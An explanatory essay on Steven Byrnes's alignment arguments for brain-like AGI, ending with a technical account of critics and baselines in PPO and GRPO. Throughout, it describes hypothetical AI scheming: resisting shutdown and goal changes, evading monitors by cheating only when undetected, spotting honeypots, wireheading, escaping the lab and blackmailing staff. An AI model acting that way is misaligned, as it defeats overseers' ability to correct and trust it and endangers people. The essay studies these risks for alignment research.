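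Researchers deal with this today by training the agent, watching what it does, and, if they don't like the result, turning it off to change the reward function or the environment. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for quite a while and then fail suddenly. Suppose an AI wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to give it a different goal. It can foresee that a new goal would make a cure less likely, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It also has reasons to acquire money, copy itself and hide its plans. Many other goals about the future would give it the same reasons, a pattern AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Planning around a shutdown takes the same skill as packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. Once an AI can do it well, its programmers may see only good behavior until they can no longer turn the AI off.

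Byrnes agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what its programmers had meant, but he doesn't think it would therefore adopt their goal. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they had intended us to eat our children. We would understand their intention and fight them anyway.

A more practical objection is that programmers could use a learned judge, called a reward model, instead of code. They already do this in RLHF, and the resulting chatbots mostly do what people mean. Byrnes replies that this training is gentle. Developers often penalize the language model for moving too far from its pretrained behavior. Without such limits, it can learn to give answers that the reward model rates highly for no good reason, such as repeating the word "bean". The limits do little harm because the language model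 already has most of its abilities. A brain-like AGI would start with none, and he thinks such gentle training would keep it from learning to do much.

Byrnes thinks training produces harmless nonsense, such as repeating "bean", because current reinforcement learning is weak outside settings like chess. Human brains can plan a Moon landing and succeed on the first attempt. An algorithm that capable would pursue a badly chosen reward just as skillfully, so the result could be a catastrophe instead of more nonsense. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until such an algorithm exists.

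### Attaching value to the wrong thing

Even if the programmers get the reward function right, the agent still judges its plans with a learned value function. Many different value functions can fit every reward the agent has received so far but give different scores to a new plan. When the agent first thinks of an invention, or of killing its operator, the value function has to score the thought by its resemblance to earlier ones. An error in that score can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which the agent pursues something that matched the rewards only in familiar situations.

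Learning can also attach value to the wrong concept from the start, as when Lisa Feldman Barrett mistook the flu for love. Early in training, an AI may also lack any concept that matches what the programmers are rewarding, so the value has to attach to some other concept.

Byrnes limits this part of the argument. A brain-like AGI would keep learning in use, so as soon as it carried out a plan, the reward function would evaluate the result and correct the value function. He thinks language model researchers worry too much about misgeneralization because they picture an AI that stops learning when its developers release it. In his view, misgeneralization matters only if the correction comes too late or never comes. That could happen because the AI has already edited its reward function, built another AGI, or sent a copy of itself out of the lab, or because it deliberately avoids the experience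 that would trigger the correction, like a person who refuses an addictive drug. These exceptions are narrow but include some of the most dangerous things an AI could do.

A commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out that the learned value function could also attach to concepts like loyalty or promise-keeping, and the agent would then plan to keep its promises. But a long search may find plans that score very well on promise-keeping only because the agent misjudges them. Any planner that works in the real world needs some protection against such errors, and the commenter suggested that the same protection could make good goals more reliable. If so, developers would have to deal with this obstacle to safety anyway to build a capable agent. Byrnes generally expects misgeneralization to make a bad reward function worse, but he doesn't dismiss the idea of using it to advantage.

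### Taking control of the reward

A value function that values reward itself fits any history of rewards. An AI that learned this value function would want to break into the program that computes its reward and set the number as high as possible. AI researchers call this wireheading. If the AI understood how it worked, it could foresee the result without having to discover it by accident.

Byrnes describes this as a Catch-22. If the thought assessors predicted the reward from every plan perfectly, they would rate wireheading very highly and the AI would do it. If they didn't, the AI's goals would differ from its reward function, which is misgeneralization by definition. He concludes that programmers should want the value function to match their intentions rather than predict reward accurately, and that they need some way to block corrections that improve its predictions but make wireheading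 more attractive.

An AI that only wanted a large number in its own memory could be dangerous even if it could set the number itself, because it would have a reason to stop people from turning it off or changing the number back. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes suggests that it could get a copy of itself out of the lab and have the copy blackmail the staff into setting the reward to its maximum. If the reward came from a button that a person pressed, the AI might torture the person until they pressed it.

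Such an AI wouldn't necessarily wirehead. An AI with other goals could refuse, like the person who refuses the drug. By Byrnes's own account, an AI that foresees the reward would pursue it only if its learned values favored getting it.

### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes's most general argument applies even when programmers try hard to reward only good behavior. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on what the AI visibly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, including rewards for winning at chess and reward models that score written answers. Curiosity rewards are an exception, because they depend on what is new to the agent.

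In *Self-dialogue*, from February 2025, he wrote that he had long been confused about whether behaviorist rewards would make a brain-like AGI scheme, but by July he was arguing that they would. He uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do something equally dangerous, even if that chance never comes.

A reward function can punish only the lies and thefts it detects. Suppose an AI has ten opportunities to cheat, and its monitor would catch nine. Undetected cheating earns +1, detected cheating earns −1, and honesty earns nothing extra.

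| Policy | Total extra reward |
|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0 |
| Always cheat | −8 |
| Cheat only when the monitor will miss it | +1 |

The punishments make indiscriminate cheating a bad policy, but they never make honesty better than selective cheating. If the monitors miss even one instance of cheating, selective cheating becomes the best of the three policies. Byrnes thinks some misses are inevitable because even careful monitors will get subtle cases wrong, so the AI gradually learns to avoid being caught.

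He then argues that an AI with this motive would, if it could get away with it, secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet to collect money and power. This "friend on the outside" would help with almost any goal. It could buy computing power for an AI whose goal is to win video games, or run experiments and hire ghostwriters for one whose goal is to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy.

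Developers could set honeypots, which are traps that look like chances to misbehave but lead to punishment. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the AI wants. Instead, the AI would learn to recognize traps better. A prisoner who gets caught escaping several times doesn't come to prefer prison, and if a riot later leaves the gate open and the guards dead, he leaves. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad but still likes good ones.

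A commenter on the 2026 essay noted that if real opportunities to cheat are rare and punishments are severe, an AI could earn less by looking for them than by being honest. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1 in the example, an AI loses on average if more than one in ten of the opportunities it takes is a trap. So traps might work on an AI that is bad at spotting them, but Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be good at it.

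He also considers whether learning would favor "follow the rules" because it is simpler than a rule with exceptions. Simplicity could decide between the two if they fit the rewards equally well, but every undetected violation is evidence for the exception. A reinforcement learning agent can already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are bad to touch except when they turn blue.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, has suggested using a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent. Byrnes at first answered that the assistants monitoring the agent would never be perfect. Rohin, a reader, objected in the comments that they need only be good enough to keep the agent from exploiting them systematically. Byrnes then revised the essay to concede that good assistants might stop the AI from progressing from minor tricks to serious scheming. But he maintained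 that the AI would still want to escape if it knew it could get away with it. He compared the AI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then wants to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they can't easily stop the child from wanting to go.

Rohin also questioned why training would produce long-term schemes. Developers reward an AI for what it did over some limited period. A plan to acquire power earns no reward if it succeeds only after that period ends, so the rewards would not favor it. Byrnes replied that people routinely plan beyond anything in their history of rewards, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan for the next 30 years. His reply relies on more than reinforcement learning, because in the brain model a distant goal can motivate someone now only if a learned value function gives the thought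 of it a high valence. An agent without anything similar might remain limited to the period its rewards cover.

Byrnes's preferred alternative is a reward function that also responds to what the AI is thinking. A commenter objected that an AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it fakes sincere behavior. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind, such as curiosity. So even if he is right about behaviorist rewards, his alternative needs a separate defense.

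### Desires that change in use

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning as long as it runs. He compares discovery to evolution, which produces variations, selects the ones that work, and builds on them. Science does the same with ideas, which is how people came to know far more than their ancestors were taught. An AI that could do this would continually change its own network. The results of a safety test would apply to the AI as it was that day, and the AI might later have new plans and new ways of understanding its situation.

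An AGI's goals might change or become unclear as it learns more about the world. Suppose an AGI wants to do whatever its programmer wants, and at first assumes the programmer's wishes are consistent. Then it learns more psychology and finds that they conflict and change with the situation. It may still have the same goal, but it is no longer clear what the goal refers to. In a more fanciful case, an AGI works helpfully for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and stops valuing people more than rocks.

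This is compatible with Byrnes's earlier point that continued learning corrects misgeneralization, because the corrections bring the AI's desires closer to its reward function, which helps only if the reward function is right. The AI might also resist correction, since keeping its current goals helps it achieve them. Byrnes is terrified by the transition from early training, when the AI would be too incompetent to interfere, to a later stage, when it could interfere and would have to want the programmers to keep correcting it.

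Byrnes doesn't think the AI's goals are certain to change for the worse. An AI that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will lead it to obey the law, so it will probably want to keep it. Developers might also use a slightly weaker, trusted AI to check some of the stronger one's decisions. But if the stronger AI has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company, its decisions depend on everything it learned in that time. Byrnes argues that the checker would almost have to redo the project to judge one of these decisions. It would also have to learn the same new ideas, which might change its own goals.

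### Where the argument needs a value function

Only some of these premises depend on a learned value function that the agent consults while planning.

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observing people supplies facts, and wants come from reward | Reinforcement learning without imitative learning |
| Social instincts are absent unless programmers write them | Reinforcement learning with a reward function that programmers choose |
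| The agent exploits loopholes in the reward function | Any effective search for high scores |
| Value attaches to the wrong concept | A learned value function consulted while planning |
| The agent foresees that controlling the reward would score well | Planning, and some way to evaluate plans it has never tried |
| Behaviorist rewards teach it to avoid being caught | Reinforcement learning, plus a value function for schemes longer than the rewards cover |
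| Desires shift after testing | Learning that continues in use |

Specification gaming has the weakest requirements, since it needs only a search that scores candidates. For example, an evolutionary search for image classifiers produced a program that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. Misgeneralization is harder to classify, because a policy with no critic can also learn habits that fit its training and fail elsewhere. However, such a policy lacks the mechanism Byrnes describes, in which a mistaken critic approves a new plan before the reward function can correct the mistake.

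### Byrnes and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Byrnes accepts much of his scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He thinks training a human-level system might need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming graphics card. He considers even a 50% chance of human survival far too optimistic. But he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that researchers can make progress on alignment.

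Yudkowsky often compares AI training to human evolution, which produced innate drives that then produced each person's desires over a lifetime. The result can depart from what the process selected for at either of these two steps. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives themselves, which leaves only one such step. He says this is probably better, although one step is enough for a disaster if nobody knows which drives to write.

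Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than how the future turns out. People who want to be good friends care about how they behave along the way, and they use their intelligence to do it well, not to find ways around it. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting a superintelligence to care only about outcomes unless someone invents a way to prevent it. One possible reason is that AIs that care only about outcomes would defeat those with other motives. But Byrnes expects a single AI to gain control early, and he thinks one with mixed motives could be powerful enough to do so. A second possible reason is that an AI's concern for outcomes would crowd out its other motives as it reflected on them, but he hasn't seen a compelling argument for that. He takes a third more seriously, which is that training itself may favor agents that care only about outcomes. He thinks this is a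 real danger with behaviorist rewards and hopes that other rewards could avoid it.

A commenter accused Byrnes of misreading Yudkowsky, and Byrnes added a note to the essay acknowledging the possibility. The commenter also worried about AIs that build other AIs. An AI that objects only to committing murders itself might build a successor without that objection, much as someone who hates touching insects is happy to let another person pick them up. An AI that wants people to stay alive would instead build a successor that wants the same.

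Byrnes replied that an AI can pass a goal on to its successors even if the goal isn't only about the distant future. If an AI wants someone to end up in power, it might imprison them to keep them safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. If it wants them to hold power continuously, it has to leave them in control now, and it would want its successors to do the same. The commenter agreed that such a goal could last but would still call it consequentialist, so the disagreement was partly about what that word means.

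Byrnes also thinks that if an AI can have mixed motives, its programmers don't need to give it a perfect idea of how the future should go. The AI could gain power and hand it over to a person or an institution, or it could arrange a long period of reflection and accept whatever people decided. He admits that handing over power could lead to a permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not to extinction. He also doubts that the goodness of a future is a well-defined quantity, so he doesn't think there is one exact answer for programmers to find.

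## Proposals to align an AI by shaping its assessors

A brain-like AGI would carry out only plans with a high enough valence, so programmers who want it to behave well have to influence what its assessors learn. Byrnes describes two ways to try this in *Two paths forward* (2026), the twelfth essay of his series. In what he calls controlled AGI, the programmers decide what the AI should want, such as to obey its supervisor or to design a better solar cell, and try to give it that desire as directly as they can. In social-instinct AGI, they work out which innate drives make people kind and write edited versions of those drives into the reward function. They don't choose the AI's desires, but trust the results because they understand the process that produced them.

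Programmers could also combine the two, for example by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts to protect against wildly unexpected behavior. Byrnes wants researchers to work on both because he isn't sure that either is possible. At the end of 2025 he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that both have severe, perhaps unsolvable problems, and that he had no better ideas.

### Training assessors for obedience

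Many assessors in the human brain predict bodily reactions like goosebumps, which an AI doesn't need, so its programmers could choose others. For safety, Byrnes suggests assessors such as "this plan involves me being helpful" and "this plan does not involve deceiving anyone". Another might be specific to the task, such as "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". He would also consider adding 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary. These would show the programmers what the AI was thinking about without affecting its choices.

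Each assessor needs a training signal. For deception, people could label videos second by second, marking when one character deceives another. As the AI watched, its deception assessor would learn to predict the labels from the AI's thoughts. Before releasing the AI, the programmers would stop the videos and freeze the assessors. A fixed formula would then combine the assessors' scores into a valence for each plan. Simply adding the scores would be dangerous, because a plan that scored −10 for honesty, −10 for avoiding harm and +100 for helpfulness would total +80, and the AI would carry it out. Byrnes would instead limit how much any single score can add, or reject a plan if any of its scores falls below a minimum.

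The videos show other people's behavior, but the programmers want the AI to have preferences about its own. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. He would be glad if an AI disliked being deceptive itself, but if it disliked deception by anyone, he would want somebody to shut it off immediately, because it would have a reason to take control of people who lie. The programmers could label the AI's own actions instead, but those labels couldn't distinguish lying from getting caught lying.

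Frozen assessors may also become unreliable when the AI thinks of something unlike anything in the videos. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect this, for instance when assessors that normally agree give conflicting scores, but he doesn't know what should happen next. If the AI rejects every doubtful plan, it may end up doing nothing, and its developers will probably make it less cautious until it is useful, whether or not it is still safe. If the program stops and asks a person to decide, that person has to make sense of billions of neural activations.

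The AI could explain its own uncertainty much better if it wanted to ask for help. But that desire would also be learned, and it could go wrong in a strange situation, such as when the supervisor is drunk or the AI has asked a leading question. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a helpful AI would want to correct its own mistakes about what people want, so small errors would tend to shrink. Byrnes doubts this because the AI would check itself using its understanding of what it means to want something, and that understanding could change too.

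### The plan for mediocre alignment

In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), Byrnes described the plan he would propose if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm the next day. He compares it to making a person love the moon. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you're impressionable enough to be completely convinced. You might spend more time looking at it, apply to be an astronaut, and try to stop a supervillain from blowing it up. In the brain model, this takes only a large increase in the valence of one concept. Programmers could make the same change in an AI by hand:

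1. Train the AI until it understands ordinary human concepts, but stop before it is able and willing to resist changes.
2. Find the neurons that represent "human flourishing", perhaps by recording which ones become active when someone in a video says the words. Then check that they represent the idea and not just a person saying it.
3. Edit the critic so that activity in those neurons produces a very high valence, and let the AI's earlier desires fade.
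4. Turn off the learning that changes its desires, or restrict it so that no other desire can ever become as strong.

The AI would also have to value ordinary means to this goal, such as recharging its battery, because no real agent can work out every action from a single goal. Byrnes would let such means gain some valence from the goal they serve, but he admits that the AI might later reflect on its life and decide to pursue them at the goal's expense.

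Steven Byrnes chose human flourishing over obedience partly because of the first-person problem. To find the neurons for "I am being sincerely helpful", the programmers would have to identify a time when the AI is being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell that from its behavior. They can find the neurons for "human flourishing" while the AI watches videos.

But the concept is only a loose bundle of associations. Suppose a plan's valence is the sum of each concept's activity times its weight, as in the cake example, and the programmers set the weight of "human flourishing" to 10 and every other weight close to 0. A plan to cure a disease activates the concept at 0.5 and gets a valence of about 5. If a plan to fill the world with a modified version of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated people, activates it at 0.6, that plan gets about 6 and the AI prefers it. Byrnes can also imagine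 the AI preventing human society from ever changing, because any change would match its concept less well. He doesn't know whether the result would be wonderful or would kill everyone.

Byrnes thinks the AI wouldn't cheat by convincing itself that people were already flourishing, because it would judge that self-deception by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not protect it by taping a white paper circle to the ceiling and deciding that the circle was the moon. A commenter replied that people do this kind of thing often. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, an oil that makes their muscles look bigger, and some people who value harmony avoid every argument, so their conflicts never get resolved. A person who has already mistaken the paper for the moon will also judge any correction by values that count the paper as the moon, and the paper is much easier to protect.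 The objection is especially serious for this proposal because step 4 preserves whatever mistake the concept contained at the time of the edit.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar approach in 2022, called "Just Retarget the Search". Byrnes expects an AI to learn its beliefs and desires in two separate structures, so programmers could edit one without changing the other. Wentworth expects one large structure that contains both, so under his plan programmers would first have to find the goal within it.

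*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* calls Byrnes's plan one of the two best its author has found, because it is specific and practical, but describes both as untested. The essay also raises the concern that developers could use a promising plan as an excuse to move at full speed. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan since 2023. He thinks it fits badly with an AI that keeps learning, and he is uneasy about giving an AI a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

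### Rebuilding human social drives

Social-instinct AGI has an advantage over this, because people already have social instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes concentrates on two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is positive when you think a friend is happy and negative when you think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way, but only when the friend is thinking about you. You therefore come to want your friends to like you and give you credit for helping them, and eventually you take pride in being the kind of person they would admire.

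Byrnes thinks people also have reversed versions of these drives, which reward them when their enemies suffer and when they pick fights. He would leave both out of an AI. He believes the circuits for enjoying an enemy's suffering and for compassion are separate enough that programmers could remove the first and strengthen the second, though this would have side effects. He warns that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

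Sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to counteract this, because in people it leads to honesty, respect for others' wishes, and pride in following good norms. He thinks an AI needs such desires to be useful at all for safety research. If an AI wanted only for you to be pleased with its answer, and you asked it for a plan to align a superintelligence, it would give you a convincing plan whether or not the plan was correct.

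It isn't clear whom the AI would sympathize with. Human brains seem to recognize people by innate cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking, and then extend sympathy to other things to different degrees. Some people care about flies, but hardly anyone cares about bacteria. An AI might treat people as we treat bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed. Sympathy can also be unpleasant, and people sometimes avoid it by shutting out someone who is suffering. An AI with the same drive would have the same reason to do so.

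Byrnes worries even more about an AI that becomes much more powerful than people, and he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could discover, so nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The optimist concludes that approval can produce a kind of pride that doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught.

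The pessimist answers that people still start to think or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. But his power was never absolute, so his example is weak evidence about an AI that nobody could stop. In his 2025 review, Byrnes called this problem probably his biggest concern about the whole approach. Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among others of comparable power, and these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs.

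Byrnes is also concerned that the AI's desires about the future will gradually crowd out its desire to behave honorably along the way. By 2026 he tentatively favored what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would take pride in working out the truth and telling people even when they didn't want to hear it. A child might take pride in an encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses because the cool older kids do, or out of love for the films. Byrnes thinks this second source of pride, love of the subject, is an important reason why people like him become devoted to the truth, and he hopes an AI could come to value the truth in the same way.

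### Raising the AI

People often suggest raising an AI, with or without special drives, in a loving family. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that some of those people lost limbs. Yudkowsky similarly argued that loving parents would not change an AI that only wants to make paperclips, because a child's response to kindness depends on machinery that this AI doesn't have. In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues proposed giving an AI human social instincts before raising it in a family, which Byrnes considers much more reasonable.

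Byrnes still doubts that it is practical. He thinks a brain-like AI might run 1,000 times as fast as a person and so get through 20 years of experience in about a week, but 2,000 hours of conversation with a parent would take 12 weeks even without breaks. Developers could shorten this by having many copies talk to different people and then merging what they learned, but a company that skipped the conversations would still have an advantage. He suggests relying mostly on videos, which developers can speed up. Programmers, unlike parents who can only hope that a teenager admires the right people, might also be able to set the valence of each person in the AI's mind directly.

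The AI would also keep learning after its childhood. Byrnes compares this to children who behave as their parents want until they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He expects an AI's reward function and the real world to matter more than its upbringing in the long run. Upbringing could still matter if the AI does something irreversible while it is young, or edits its own code to make its childhood desires permanent.

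The AI's developers couldn't infer that it would be kind from the fact that people with the same instincts often are, because its upbringing would be so unusual and any copy of the human drives would be incomplete. They would need to understand exactly how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes says would take a textbook that nobody has written. A safe AI might also lose out commercially. He expects competition to favor loosening the control over controlled AGIs, and to favor selfish social-instinct AGIs over generous ones.

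### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Sympathy and approval rewards both depend on what the agent is thinking, so neither is behaviorist. Byrnes explains why this could matter with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An all-powerful being called Omega offers you a button. If you press it, a speck of dust will annoy an alien you can never meet, and 100,000 people will avoid getting HIV. You press it. Omega comes back every day with a worse offer. By day 10, pressing the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get your spouse a small bubble tea. You refuse, even though nobody would ever find out if you pressed it.

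An AI with a behaviorist reward might learn to accept such offers, since nothing punishes it for harm that nobody detects. Byrnes would refuse because thinking about the suffering aliens makes him feel bad, whether or not anyone can see what he did.

The innate circuits behind compassion respond to things like human faces and voices, and the aliens have neither. Byrnes proposes that these circuits train a detector to find patterns in a person's thoughts that indicate the presence of somebody with feelings. The detector learns only while an actual person is present, but it keeps working at other times. Thoughts of distant aliens can therefore set it off, and the lack of a face doesn't teach it that nobody is there. If it learned all the time, every harm to someone out of sight would train it to respond less, and compassion for strangers would gradually disappear.

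To build this into an AI, programmers would have to write the innate cues, decide when the detector should learn, and turn its output into a reward. Byrnes thinks that safe reinforcement learning requires some reward that depends on the AI's thoughts, but he doesn't claim that every such reward would make it safe.

### Correcting desires too little or too much

The detector is one way to decide when an AI's desires should change. A brain-like AGI would learn facts and desires separately, so its programmers could slow or stop the learning of desires without limiting what it knows.

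If the AI never stops learning desires, they fit its reward function more and more closely, including the parts its programmers got wrong. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an AI whose reward included human feedback might eventually kidnap people's families to make them give good feedback. Setting the learning rate to zero prevents further over-sculpting, but the AI then has to apply old desires to a world it understands in new ways, with nothing to correct them. Its desires also depend on whatever it happened to learn before then. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting.

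Byrnes thinks that turning off all learning of desires at a set time is too crude, though more selective limits might help. The plan for mediocre alignment is close to the under-sculpting extreme, because it makes one large edit and then blocks most further changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that never stops updating its values is at the other extreme. Human compassion falls in between, since he thinks parts of it learn only in certain situations.

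An AI could also limit these changes itself by avoiding certain experiences, like the person who refuses an addictive drug, or by editing its own learning rate, which people can't easily do. Whether this resistance is good depends on whether the AI's desires were good to begin with. Byrnes doesn't think an AI would inevitably resist, since people often look back over decades and are glad their desires changed.

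No setting of the learning rate is clearly safe. The same AI could exploit a mistake in its reward function in one area and act on an outdated desire in another. Byrnes says he thinks "the whole spectrum stinks" between the two extremes, and he offers no solution.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes imagines researchers who have nearly built a brain-like AGI and now have to write its reward function. They won't know what to write, and trial and error will no longer be safe. He hopes they will find a literature with clear explanations and workable ideas, and in 2025 he called for a field of reward function design to create one. His plan for 2026 included writing pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and working out which parts researchers could test in advance.

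Much of this work would be neuroscience. In the final essay of the series, Byrnes asks researchers to find the innate circuits behind social behavior, which he expects to be relatively simple functions, and to explain how they lead to moral thought after a lifetime of learning. Other designs are not based on the brain. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* recommended the corrigibility transformation, a method that changes an AI's goal so that the AI lets people shut it down but remains useful. The method assumes that the AI tries to maximize its reward and judges actions only by their consequences. Researchers who use it would therefore want the AI's desires to match the reward closely, which Byrnes usually tries to avoid.

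### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a similar architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent tries to minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Programmers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and learning never changes it. It measures the agent's immediate discomfort, so it has the role of innate drives. The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost, which it learns to do from stored past states and the costs that followed them. The agent plans with a learned model of the world and chooses the actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost could be low when a robot stands up, encounters something new, or sees joy in people nearby. The last of these would give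 the robot a form of empathy.

Byrnes replied in 2023 that the design didn't solve the technical alignment problem. A fixed intrinsic cost can't drift, but it can be wrong from the start, and LeCun didn't explain how to write one that would make a powerful AI care about people. Code that detects joy has to rely on some measurable sign of it, such as smiling. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could raise its score by forcing people to produce them or by altering the people.

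In August 2025, LeCun wrote that AI systems should have hardwired objectives and guardrails, like animal instincts, and named empathy and submission to humans as two of them. In Byrnes's terms, this combines social-instinct AGI with controlled AGI. LeCun described what these drives should achieve, but the difficulty Byrnes raised is how to write them as code.

### Access and evidence

The proposals differ in which parts of an AI developers have to be able to read or change.

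| Proposal | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Assessors trained for obedience | Separate evaluators that affect which plans the AI chooses |
| Plan for mediocre alignment | A readable concept and a separate critic to edit |
| Sympathy and approval rewards | Control of the reward, and a signal that shows when the AI is thinking about people |
| Selective limits on changes in desire | Control over when the AI's values update, separately from its knowledge |
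| LeCun's cost and critic | Control of the intrinsic cost, and a separate critic that learns from it |

Nobody has tested any of these proposals on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. Byrnes says this is one reason he finds alignment harder than neuroscience, where he can check his ideas against many existing experiments. Human kindness is evidence that some reward function can produce a kind agent under human conditions, but it doesn't show that an edited copy of that function would work in a machine.

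The closest experiments use language models. Researchers at the company AE Studio fine-tuned several models so that their internal activity when processing statements about themselves was more similar to their activity when processing statements about others. They reported that the models then deceived people less often in simple test scenarios. The training borrows an idea from human empathy, but it changed the models' internal activity directly, without a social reward or a critic.

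In the comments under his 2023 plan, Byrnes wrote that it could become directly relevant to language models if developers built reinforcement learning agents out of them, depending on the details. He considered RLHF only a very small step in that direction.

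## What a value function does, and what is lost when it is removed

Byrnes's plan for mediocre alignment needs a critic that programmers can edit, and many language models have never had one. The valence assessor in the brain model has several functions, and even the language models that trained alongside a critic used it for only some of them. Whether each of his arguments about learned values holds without a critic therefore depends on which of those functions it requires.

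### Three jobs under one name

In the brain model, the valence assessor does three jobs for the person who climbs the stairs for a sweater. The first is choice, because its estimate determines whether the plan continues. The second is credit assignment, the reinforcement learning term for working out which of many steps deserve credit for the result. Changes in valence along the way train the thought generator, so that thoughts that led somewhere good come to mind more easily in future. The third is continued teaching. The assessor keeps learning for life, because a brain has no point at which training ends and use begins. Someone who finds moth holes in the sweater will think of it with less enthusiasm next winter.

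An artificial system can have some of these without the others. Suppose a company trains a chess program with a critic and then sells it with all its parameters fixed. During a match, the critic still helps choose moves by scoring the positions that the program looks ahead to, but it no longer trains the program.

In a language model, the critic usually does even less. The best-known training algorithm with a critic is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also limits how far one update can push the probability of a token. Lambert says it was widely known that ChatGPT's developers used a variant of PPO. He describes the critic as an additional copy of the language model that estimates the final score at every token. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reward model stays fixed during training, while the critic is updated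 after every batch of answers so that its estimates keep up with the current policy.

This critic evaluates answers that the language model has already finished writing. Its only role is to help calculate the next update. After training, the policy alone writes the answers, so the developers can discard the critic without changing the model's answers.

### Subtracting a baseline

Policy-gradient training needs to know whether an answer did better or worse than expected, and a critic is one way to supply the expectation. The average update to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, is proportional to

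g = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the text so far, aₜ is the next token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives that token. The gradient, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more likely. Gₜ is the return from that point on, and b(sₜ) is the baseline, the score the algorithm predicted. E is the average over everything the model might write.

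It may seem that a bad baseline would teach the model the wrong thing. On average it doesn't, as long as the baseline depends only on the text so far and not on the token the model chose. The baseline's average contribution to the update at any point is

b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step works because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so the probabilities cancel. The second works because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

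The baseline affects how much the updates vary. Suppose the model picks one of two words with equal probability, and a single weight controls the choice. The first word gets a reward of 11 and the second gets 10. In the standard formula, the update is the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by a gradient of +0.5 for the first word and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, the update is 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 if the model picks the first word and 10 × (−0.5) = −5 if it picks the second. The average is +0.25, which correctly favors the first word, but the individual updates are so much larger that training would need many samples to average them out. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 for the first word and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 for the second, so the average is the same but the updates no longer vary.

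### Four answers to one question

Critic-free methods calculate the baseline from the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The most widely used is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced. Suppose a model writes four answers to a math problem, and a checking program scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage (their score minus the baseline) of +0.5, and the wrong ones have −0.5. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the scores, also 0.5, to get +1 and −1.

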